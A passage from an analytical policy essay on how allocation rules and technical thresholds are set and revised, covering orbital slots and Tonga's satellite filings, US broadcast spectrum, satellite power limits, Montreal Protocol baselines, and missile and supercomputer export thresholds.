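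Even if the claim had succeeded, it would not have helped poor countries away from the equator, such as Nepal and Chad. It would have replaced early users' privilege with one for equatorial countries.

The equatorial states repeated the claim in a formal reservation at the 1977 conference on broadcasting satellites, according to *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites. Other governments debated it during the 1980s but did not take it seriously, as Oberst (2002) recalls in *Equitable Access To Space*. In 2015 the United States and 16 other countries were still telling Colombia, in a statement published by the ITU, that they could not recognise such claims.

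A demand for guaranteed access to the orbit, rather than ownership of it, got much further. Poorer countries wanted the ITU to plan the orbit in advance and set aside a share for each state, whether or not the state was ready to use it. The United States preferred to keep first come, first served. American officials argued that an unused reservation wastes a scarce position and that nobody can sensibly plan around technology that does not exist yet. Both objections have some force, but they also served the interests of the United States, which had the most satellites.

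The 1977 conference had already produced a plan of this kind for television satellites outside the Americas. For ordinary communications satellites, governments agreed on the principle of a plan at a 1985 conference. That year, Andean ministers also adopted a resolution on equitable use, which Colombia's ambassador, Alban Holguin, circulated at the United Nations. The plan, written at a second conference in 1988, gave every ITU member at least one orbital position and 800 megahertz of spectrum, enough for a satellite covering its own territory. The planners placed these shares in bands that existing satellites had barely begun to use. Bands outside the plans remained first come, first served.

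A reserved position is worth much less without a satellite. A satellite could cost more than $100 million at the time, and one that served only a small country might never pay for itself, so many of the reserved shares stayed empty. Unused positions planned for television also lost protection from interference as other countries added satellites around them, and in 2019 the ITU had to open a special filing window for the countries worst affected. Dozens used it, most of them African.

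### What bargaining power could decide

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner used this history to argue that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which good outcome to choose. He was criticising the usual scholarly account of international rules, in which states cooperate to escape outcomes that are bad for everybody and the difficulty lies in information and trust.

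Suppose that first come, first served is worth 10 to the rich countries and 2 to the poor ones, while planned shares are worth 7 and 5. With no agreement, interference leaves each side with 1. Both sides prefer either system to none, but both systems lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing, so sharing information won't settle the choice between them. That choice depends on who can threaten to walk away, who writes the agenda and who can block the alternative.

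Krasner compared several areas of communications and found that no common rules emerged where power was lopsided and states disagreed about principles. Photographing other countries from space is an example, because a state with satellites could do it without other states' cooperation. Rules did form for radio spectrum, because no country can secure a clear channel alone. Almost any government can run a transmitter that ruins another country's reception, so strong states needed weak ones to cooperate. Those rules changed as the balance of power shifted.

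Krasner's theory seems to fit 1988 well. Poorer countries had enough votes, and could cause enough trouble, to win a guarantee, but not to take anything from those already in orbit. Their voting strength was limited because an ITU member can enter a reservation against a decision it finds unacceptable, and OTA listed leaving the organisation and changing its voting formula among the options open to the United States. Established users also gave up little, since the guarantee used bands that hardly anybody had filled. The theory would have faced a harder test if the latecomers had asked for positions already in use.

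### Tonga's sixteen positions

First come, first served also let small states claim orbital positions, because for decades filing cost nothing and required no proof that the filer could afford a satellite. Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the satellite operator owned by more than a hundred governments, noticed this and suggested to the king of Tonga that his country claim some. On 23 March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, claimed 16 positions over Asia and the Pacific, almost 9 percent of the world total. It planned to lease them for about $2 million a year each, as van Fossen (1999) recounts in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*.

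Intelsat protested that Tonga was speculating in a public resource, and Colombia objected on grounds of equitable access, but Tonga had followed the procedure. In June 1991 it agreed to keep six orbital positions and drop the rest, and it soon added three. Its nine positions made it the world's sixth-largest claimant.

Tonga found its orbital positions harder to defend than to get. In 1992 an Indonesian company moved an old satellite into a position the ITU had recognised as Tonga's. Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian links, and the two governments agreed to share the position, but by 1996 Tonga was accusing Indonesia of jamming. China put a satellite close to another Tongan position in 1994, then moved it to a Tongan position that was not in use, and the satellite's owners began paying Tonga fees.

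An open rule let Tonga claim orbital positions as a latecomer, but the proceeds went mainly to people who understood the rule, not to the country. A princess came to hold 60 percent of the company that managed the positions, and two Americans at first held the other 40 percent. The venture is sometimes described as a victory for a small country, though van Fossen found that it had contributed little to Tonga's internal development.

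Tonga's filings led to recognition of the problem of "paper satellites", which exist only as entries in the register. The ITU began charging fees in 1999. In 2009 it asked governments to clear out unused entries, and the review removed 145 networks, 45 percent of those it examined. A conference did not define "bringing into use" until 2012. Enforcement remained delicate because the ITU is reluctant to accuse governments of lying. In one case that Galeriu describes, the ITU's board had no proof that an Iranian satellite existed and good reason to think that other satellites had been used in its place. The board still let Iran keep the entry, and told it to coordinate with France and Saudi Arabia.

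A country can also meet a deadline with a cheap old satellite. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that Tonga had moved an ageing satellite, which doubters considered a placeholder, into one of its orbital positions. As recently as October 2023, SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, filed for a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga, as de Selding (2023) reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*.

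### Three-year licences that lasted

A government should find it easier to take spectrum back within its own country, where it doesn't have to bargain with other states. The United States tried to ensure this from the beginning. The Radio Act of 1927 allowed private companies to use channels but not to own them. Broadcasting licences lasted at most three years, and applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency against the government's power to regulate it.

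Renewal nevertheless became routine because stations had invested in equipment and audiences, and regulators hesitated to destroy a working business for an untried applicant. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took a Boston television licence from its holder in 1969 and gave it to a challenger, broadcasters campaigned hard against a repeat. The courts later accepted that a station with a good record could expect renewal. In 1996 Congress lengthened the licence term to eight years and barred the FCC from considering a rival unless it had first found the existing station unfit. By then many owners had bought their stations at prices based on expected renewal, so taking back a licence would have caused losses for people who had not been given it for free.

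Congress could give new services new bands and leave the old ones alone as long as engineers kept opening higher frequencies. Snider (2001), in *Political Spectrum*, compares the resulting allocation chart to a "living-history museum" of applications from a bygone era. Mobile phones ended this arrangement because they needed frequencies that travel well through walls, and television stations held many of them.

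The FCC responded with the incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, which paid stations to give up their channels. The FCC first offered each station a high price and then kept lowering it, and a station could drop out at any point and stay on the air. Mobile companies then bid for the spectrum that the departing stations would free. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC tried again with a plan to free less spectrum.

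| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Price to clear it | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

In the end, 175 stations shared $10.05 billion, or about $120 million for each megahertz cleared. Many stayed in business by sharing a channel with another station. Nearly a thousand stations had to change frequency, and Congress set aside up to $2.75 billion for the moves. The first three rows show how steeply the price rises when a buyer needs almost everybody to leave. In crowded cities, the FCC could not clear the larger targets without particular stations, so those stations could hold out for a higher price.

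The stations' licences gave them no legal ownership of the spectrum, but moving them still took $10 billion and a decade. The money was mostly a transfer, and the buyers paid nearly twice as much, so the country as a whole probably came out ahead. The delay may have done more harm. The FCC proposed the auction in 2010, Congress authorised it in 2012, and the last stations moved in 2020.

### The power limits of 2000

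Since about 2019, companies have launched thousands of satellites into low orbits, a few hundred kilometres up. These satellites cross the sky quickly, so a system needs many of them, but their signals arrive with less delay because they travel a shorter distance. They also use some of the same frequencies as geostationary satellites. The signal from a satellite 550 kilometres overhead is about 4,000 times as strong on the ground as that from a geostationary satellite of equal power at 36,000 kilometres, so without some restraint it could easily overwhelm the older service's signal.

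The ITU's restraint is a limit on "equivalent power flux density", or EPFD. In simplified form, the calculation adds up the signals that reach a geostationary operator's dish from all the satellites in a low-orbit system:

EPFD = Σ Pᵢ / (4π dᵢ²) × gᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the power that satellite i radiates towards the dish, dᵢ is its distance from the dish, and gᵢ is the dish's sensitivity in that direction, which is 1 straight along the beam and drops steeply to either side. To stay under the limit, a low-orbit operator can lower its power, switch off satellites that pass near the dish's line of sight, or serve the same area with fewer satellites at once.

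Engineers developed the limits in the late 1990s from theoretical designs for low-orbit systems, and an ITU conference adopted them in 2000. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) argues that they now protect geostationary satellites far more than necessary. In practice, they allow a low-orbit system about one satellite per area and frequency, though tests suggest that eight would do no harm. The official ITU software makes the limits stricter in practice by assuming that an operator always picks the satellite in the worst position. The limits also apply even when the two operators have agreed on something else, which makes them more rigid than the ordinary queue, where an earlier user can bargain.

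The FCC estimates that relaxing the limits could raise capacity by 100 to 700 percent with the same satellites. It also cites a study that puts the worldwide benefit of replacing the limits at between $10 billion and $100 billion. These estimates warrant caution because the dollar range is wide and the FCC openly aims to help the American space industry. Geostationary operators would bear any extra interference, so a country that relies on one of their satellites has reason to want it protected.

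In 2023, governments refused to put revision of the limits on the agenda of the next world radio conference, although ten countries, including the United States, had co-signed the proposal. They allowed technical studies, but "without any regulatory consequences". In 2019, the ITU had already chosen a more flexible test for higher bands, where it had no earlier limits, based on how much service a geostationary user loses.

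The United States then acted alone. The FCC gave SpaceX a waiver on 9 January 2026 and Amazon a similar one on 20 February. On 30 April it adopted replacement rules for operations in the United States, and most of them took effect on 13 July. The rules allow a low-orbit system to reduce a geostationary link's average throughput by up to 3 percent and make the link unavailable for up to an extra 0.1 percent of the time, unless the operators agree on other terms.

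A satellite network earns money all over the world, however, and many countries copy ITU rules into their own law, according to *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), which favours revision. Low-orbit operators including Amazon formed their own trade association in June (Jewett, 2026, *LEO Operators Launch New Industry Group for NGSO Issues*). American officials have been courting foreign regulators (Clark, 2026, *NTIA Touts Efforts to Court Foreign Regulators for 2027 World Radiocommunications Summit*), and by late November the United States had settled its positions on 20 agenda items for the conference (SatNews, 2026, *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations*).

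The conference meets in Shanghai in October and November 2027. Delegates will receive the studies there, but each conference normally sets the agenda for the next one, three or four years later. Unless governments make an exception, the limits can't change until around 2031. In 1979 the United States was defending first come, first served against countries that called it unfair to latecomers. It now wants to loosen a rule that protects earlier entrants, and it needs votes from many of the same countries to do so.

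## How did the ozone treaty set its baselines, and why could it revise them?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and solvents. Like the register of radio frequencies, the treaty favoured existing users, because it based each country's allowance on its past use. But its parties replaced the original CFC limits twice within five years, and the industrialised countries' allowances fell to zero in 1996.

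### Past use as future allowance

The original text, in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals for putting out fires. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It also weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage one tonne does compared with a tonne of the common CFC-11. A country's yearly CFC allowance was therefore

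allowance = (1 − c) × Σ (tonnes of chemical i consumed in 1986 × potential of i)

where c is the required cut: nothing from July 1989, 20 percent from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998.

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, have 50 million people each. In 1986, A used 50,000 weighted tonnes, or 1 kg per person, and B used 20,000, or 0.4 kg per person.

| Required cut | A's allowance (tonnes) | B's allowance (tonnes) | Gap (tonnes) |
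|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the 50 percent cut, A may still use more than B was allowed before it. Dividing the same total equally per person would give each country 17,500 tonnes, so A would have to cut its use by 65 percent and B by 12.5 percent. The treaty was pointless without the heavy users, and they were very unlikely to sign on those terms.

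One exception let a party add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 production. The factories had to be ordered or begun before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the treaty, and provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The party also had to finish them by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption within 0.5 kg per person. The clause names no country, but it suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 included new CFC plants. Even so, the Soviet delegate asked the parties at their first meeting to make the treaty more flexible.

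Article 5 let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person postpone every limit by ten years, as long as it stayed under that figure. Its baseline would then be its average use in 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. If a third country had 50 million people and used 5,000 tonnes in 1986, it could therefore triple its use while A and B were cutting theirs, and the growth would raise its later allowance.

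### Changing the limits without ratification

The parties can change the treaty by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment can add new chemicals or institutions, but it binds only the governments that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. It binds every party, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice.

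Adjustments to the treaty bind all parties much faster than amendments do. The parties adjusted the CFC schedule in Copenhagen in November 1992, and the new dates bound all of them from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which added a new family of chemicals, had been ratified by 176 of the 198 parties by November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the 22 that had not ratified it.

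The drafters expected the limits to be revised and required the parties to reassess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. They also made further cuts the default. The 50 percent cut would happen in 1998 unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. This meant that a blocking minority, which usually protects existing rights, would have protected the scheduled reduction in them.

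Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the votes of two thirds of the parties, and those parties had to account for at least half of consumption. A few heavy users could therefore block a change that nearly every other party wanted. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two thirds include a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the rest. With all 198 parties present and voting, 144 of them under Article 5, it takes 67 votes to block an adjustment, or 27 if they all come from the industrialised side. No government can block an adjustment alone, whereas more than thirty can each block an amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

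In practice the parties decide by consensus. In July 2026 a contest for a committee seat raised the prospect of the treaty's first vote, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the parties. The voting rule still affects the bargaining, because a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

### Why the heavy users agreed

The parties soon used this procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete end to CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date up to 1996, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. The paper also reports that the modest first limits created a market for substitutes, and that many businesses complied at no cost or even at a profit.

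The industry had begun to drop its opposition to regulation before the treaty existed. About 500 American companies that made or used CFCs endorsed international regulation in 1986, and European producers feared that the Americans were ahead in developing substitutes. Du Pont, one of the largest producers, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company with a substitute to sell gains if the old product is phased out sooner, so the investment that followed the first rule created support for tightening it. This reversed the usual pattern, in which companies that have adapted to a rule want to keep it as it is.

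Good adjustment rules would probably not have been enough without substitutes for the controlled chemicals. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill soil pests, came under the same rules, but American strawberry growers had no replacement they liked. The United States obtained exemptions for more than a decade after the official 2005 phase-out date.

Developing countries had a different reason to hesitate, since they had done little of the damage but would have to pay for new equipment. China took part in the Montreal conference and India only observed it, and neither joined at first. The treaty discouraged staying out by banning its parties from importing CFCs from non-parties. The 1990 London meeting then added an incentive to join, the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

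The fund started with $240 million for 1991 to 1993. It has since approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technology and economics panel. In 2007, the parties told developing countries to move faster on a second group of chemicals and, in the same decision, told the fund to revise its refusal to convert factories built after 1995 (Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Decision XIX/6*). China alone was later to receive more than $350 million for reducing production of one of those chemicals (Inside Climate News, 2021).

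Future revisions may have less funding. The panel estimated that the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### China is still in the developing-country class

The parties have revised the limits many times but have barely changed which countries fall under Article 5. A few countries, including Slovenia, Malta and Romania, asked to leave the group around the time they joined the European Union. China remains in it, although it is now the world's largest producer of refrigerant gases. Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea also remain.

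The parties drew up a list of developing countries in 1989 rather than defining them by income, and the consumption test covered only the chemicals in the original treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the amended test applied on the day a country joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. Repeating the test now would achieve nothing, because hardly anyone uses CFCs and even the richest countries would pass. Like the country lists in the 1992 climate treaty, Article 5 preserves a judgement about which countries were poor at the time.

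Other rules have made the class of Article 5 countries harder to change. Article 5 status decides whether a country can receive money from the fund, whether it gets later deadlines for each new group of chemicals, and which half of the double majority it votes in. Article 5 countries make up 73 percent of the parties, and few of them would want a precedent for removing a country from the class when its economy has grown.

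However, China's status is less of a privilege than it looks, because it has delayed the country's obligations without removing them. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) quotes a Chinese official who credits China with more than half of the ozone-depleting chemicals that developing countries have phased out. Paying China to stop using these chemicals probably did more to protect the ozone layer than arguing about its classification.

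### Baselines built on earlier baselines

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, but much less. Few countries had used many HCFCs by 1989, so a baseline of past HCFC use alone would have left little room for the switch. The parties therefore set each industrialised country's baseline at its 1989 HCFC use plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC use. They first chose 3.1 percent, then in 1995 lowered it to 2.8 percent, the figure in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*.

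The 2.8 percent addition allows a large tonnage of HCFCs. If country A still used 50,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, the addition would be 1,400 weighted tonnes. HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so A could use about 25,000 actual tonnes of it. B could use about 10,000, so the old ratio of 2.5 to 1 would carry over to the new chemical.

For developing countries, the parties changed the baseline year. The old schedule would have frozen these countries' HCFC use at its 2015 level until 2040, according to *Montreal Adjustment*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The 2007 adjustment instead set the baseline at the average of 2009 and 2010, with a freeze in 2013 and cuts from 2015. The campaign group EIA (2007) had wanted a 2007 baseline because it feared "spiralling" production. The parties still chose future years, but they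 left companies only three years to build up their use instead of eight.

The next replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment divides the parties into four groups, each with its own schedule and formula. It measures HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Group | Average HFC use in | Added share of HCFC baseline | First limit | Final cut |
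|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011–13 | 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most Article 5 countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

The later window in the last row benefits countries whose demand for air conditioning is growing. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts the growth of HFC consumption in 2016 at 10 to 15 percent a year. At that rate, setting the window four years later raises the HFC part of a baseline by 46 to 75 percent.

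Later baselines also include part of earlier ones. An industrialised country's HFC baseline includes 15 percent of its HCFC baseline, which includes 2.8 percent of its CFC use in 1989. Its HFC allowance in 2026 therefore still depends slightly on how many CFCs it used in 1989. If A's CFCs were all CFC-12, a powerful greenhouse gas, they would add 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to its HFC baseline, compared with 0.9 million for B.

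### Did anyone raise their use to get a larger baseline?

A baseline rewards past use, so anyone who expects one has a reason to use more beforehand. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for this effect in production figures for the two main CFCs from 1958 to 1987. Only the United States published national data, so they modelled two players, the United States and everyone else, mostly Western Europe and Japan. They estimated how many extra tonnes each player produced for every extra tonne the other produced.

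| Period | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–74, before scientists suspected harm | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–82, after the first warnings | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–87, during negotiations | 0.58 | 1.78 |

Researchers concluded that producers outside the United States anticipated the treaty, and that strategic production added about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs, roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs ever made. American producers became more restrained, which would have given their country a smaller baseline.

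The evidence for gaming is weaker than the 200,000-tonne figure suggests. That figure measures the change since the first period, and most of the change had happened by 1982, before negotiations on limits began. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and Western Europe did not, which could explain much of the change. The model also uses only 30 yearly observations. Auffhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they would need figures for individual companies or plants to separate the possible motives.

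More direct evidence comes from China before its HFC baseline years. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes 2019 as a critical year for HFC producers, some of which hurried to finish factories before 2020 so that they could compete for quotas later. Annual capacity for one refrigerant, R32, rose by 80,000 tonnes in 2019. The companies had seen prices rise when China introduced quotas for HCFCs, and they expected the same for HFCs. HFC prices did climb steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association.

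HFC use in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, the year after the baseline period ended for most of them. Gaming the baseline would produce that pattern, but so would a weak Chinese property market, because new flats need air conditioners. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported that China also began to restrain HFC production about two years before it had to. That is hard to reconcile with a government trying to maximise its baseline above all else, though restraint at that point also suited companies that had already built their factories.

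A country can get a generous baseline without gaming the formula. China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, only 85 percent of its cap, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Part of the reason is that the formula adds 65 percent of a developing country's HCFC baseline to its HFC use. *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021), from the Green Cooling Initiative, explains that negotiators expected developing countries to still be using about that much HCFC in 2020, but many had cut much faster with help from the fund. For example, a country with an HCFC baseline of 100 might have cut its HCFC use to 20 and be using 40 of HFCs. Its HFC baseline would be 40 + 65 = 105, although its use of both chemicals together is only 60.

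Chance can also make a baseline too small. The pandemic depressed imports in 2020 and 2021, which lowered some small countries' baselines and made it hard for them to stay under the freeze. The parties therefore postponed any review of compliance for a list of countries, including Botswana, Cuba and Mongolia, until they have data for 2026 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/16*).

India's baseline period ends on 31 December 2026, and governments then have nine months to report that year's figures. TEAP found India's reported HFC production well below its future limit. This does not rule out gaming, because the same 65 percent addition raises India's limit.

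### Why the unequal baselines faded

The original treaty's last step was the 50 percent cut, so its quotas would have been permanent, and A could have kept using 15,000 tonnes a year more than B. From the start of 1996 to the end of 2026, that difference would have added up to nearly half a million tonnes, but under the schedule the parties adopted in 1992 it is zero. Each percentage cut short of 100 keeps the ratio between two allowances the same but narrows the gap, and a 100 percent cut eliminates it. The extra allowance for Soviet factories disappeared in the same way, without anybody having to repeal it.

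This also made revision easier to negotiate. A fairer division in 1990 would have required taking allowances from some countries and giving them to others. Governments could set an end date without agreeing on who deserved what. The remaining arguments were about speed and money, on which governments can usually compromise.

The Kigali Amendment requires countries to reduce HFCs but not to eliminate them. If country A has an HFC baseline of 100 and country B has one of 40, they will be allowed 15 and 6 a year from 2036 onward. The parties could lower those limits to zero by adjustment, which would bind every country that has ratified the amendment, but they have not yet set a date for doing so.

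## What happens to a technical threshold when the technology outgrows it?

The ozone treaty limited quantities of known chemicals, and a tonne of CFC-11 did as much damage in 1995 as in 1986. A threshold on a fast-moving technology is harder to keep accurate because it usually measures something easy to count rather than the danger itself, and the relation between the two changes. Two export rules share this problem with the compute thresholds in AI law. One restricts missiles by range and payload, and its numbers have not changed since 1987. The other restricted computers by speed, and the United States raised its limit nearly a thousandfold in about a decade.

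### A missile line that caught drones

Five Western governments began talks on missile exports in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined them later. Their interim agreement of 1985 defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, as NTI recounts. The seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. The 500 kg payload was the nominal weight of a crude nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. The 300 km range roughly matched the distances in the smallest regions where the negotiators could imagine a nuclear war.

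A system that reaches both numbers belongs to Category I, and members are supposed to refuse almost every request to export one. Category II covers less capable systems and many components, and governments have much more discretion over exporting them. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legally binding obligations. It now has 35 members, and each issues its own export licences.

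The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) shows that the original guidelines covered nuclear delivery systems "other than manned aircraft". They therefore exempted fighter jets but treated aircraft without pilots as missiles. This hardly mattered when most drones were small scouts or practice targets. But the American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 1,000 km, which puts it in Category I. The F-16 is exempt, although it is more than four times as fast and can carry a nuclear bomb.

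*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argues that such drones technically met the definition without posing the nuclear threat behind it. That is fair for nuclear weapons, since a slow propeller aircraft is a poor way to deliver one against decent air defences. It is less convincing for chemical and biological weapons, which the members had added to the regime's purpose after inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for them.

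That earlier change shows that the members could revise their guidelines when they all wanted stricter ones, though they kept the 300 km and 500 kg line and added restrictions below it. In March 2018 the United States proposed loosening the line for drones, but the members did not agree. The MTCR works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block the proposal.

On 24 July 2020, the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, among the aircraft affected. The Biden administration kept the policy. Faster, jet-powered drones still faced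 the old presumption of denial until 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone exports in the same way as fighter aircraft exports. Mahoney and Thelen's term for this kind of change is conversion.

Other suppliers had won a good deal of business by then. The Washington Institute (2025) describes rivals expanding their arms sales and influence across the Middle East and Africa. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq. Turkey, which is a member, sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries. The TB2 carries about 150 kg, far below the threshold, and China's Wing Loong II has an advertised payload of 480 kg, just below it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the 2025 change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

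The missile rule was only one reason for these sales. Chinese and Turkish drones were much cheaper, and their sellers asked fewer questions about how buyers would use them. The United States also had other reasons to refuse sales. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that Washington withheld large drones from Ukraine because it feared an enemy would capture the technology. Still, most of the rule's burden fell on the United States, which made the largest drones and took the threshold most seriously.

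CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 change modest and argues that the United States should send more missiles and drones to friendly countries. However, each reinterpretation makes the threshold less useful for restraining other countries. Russia can decide that one of its own products does not count as a missile, and the United States is now badly placed to object.

### Computer limits that kept moving

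Governments controlled exports of powerful computers because the machines helped to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The American rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of calculated peak speed that a computer might never reach in practice. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

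In January 1996 the Commerce Department divided the world into four tiers:

- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, had no limit.
- Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
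- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gives different reasons for the two higher limits. Officials chose 7,000 MTOPS because they expected computers of that speed to be on sale almost everywhere within two years, and 10,000 because computers at and above that speed had many strategic uses. They expected to revise the limits after 18 to 24 months. Later revisions were mostly based on expected availability, and by February 2000 a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get a 20,000 MTOPS machine without a licence.

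| Announced | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The table doesn't show the fight with Congress that took place between its first two rows. Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and 17 American computers ended up illegally in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded with a section of the defence act for fiscal year 1998. The Clinton administration and the computer industry both fought the section, but President Clinton signed the act in November 1997.

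The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which first proposed the measure, reprints the law in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 had to notify the government, and needed a licence if any of five agencies objected within ten days. The president could raise the 2,000 figure without congressional approval, but he first had to send Congress a report on foreign supply, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. The new figure took effect only 180 days after the report, which gave Congress time to react.

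If computing speed doubles every 18 months, it rises by 26 percent during the six-month congressional waiting period. In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to require notice before export, while an increase in the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS was waiting to take effect the following January. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* recalls that Apple ran an advertisement joking that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. The law required only notice, and then a licence if an agency objected, though Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* calls this a ban.

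*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony by an official of Congress's audit office, explains that the limit for civilian buyers rose immediately in February 2000, while the notification level and the military limit had to wait. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge, had predicted that the delay would encourage the government to act "sooner rather than later". The delay gave officials a reason to base limits on what they expected the market to offer. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

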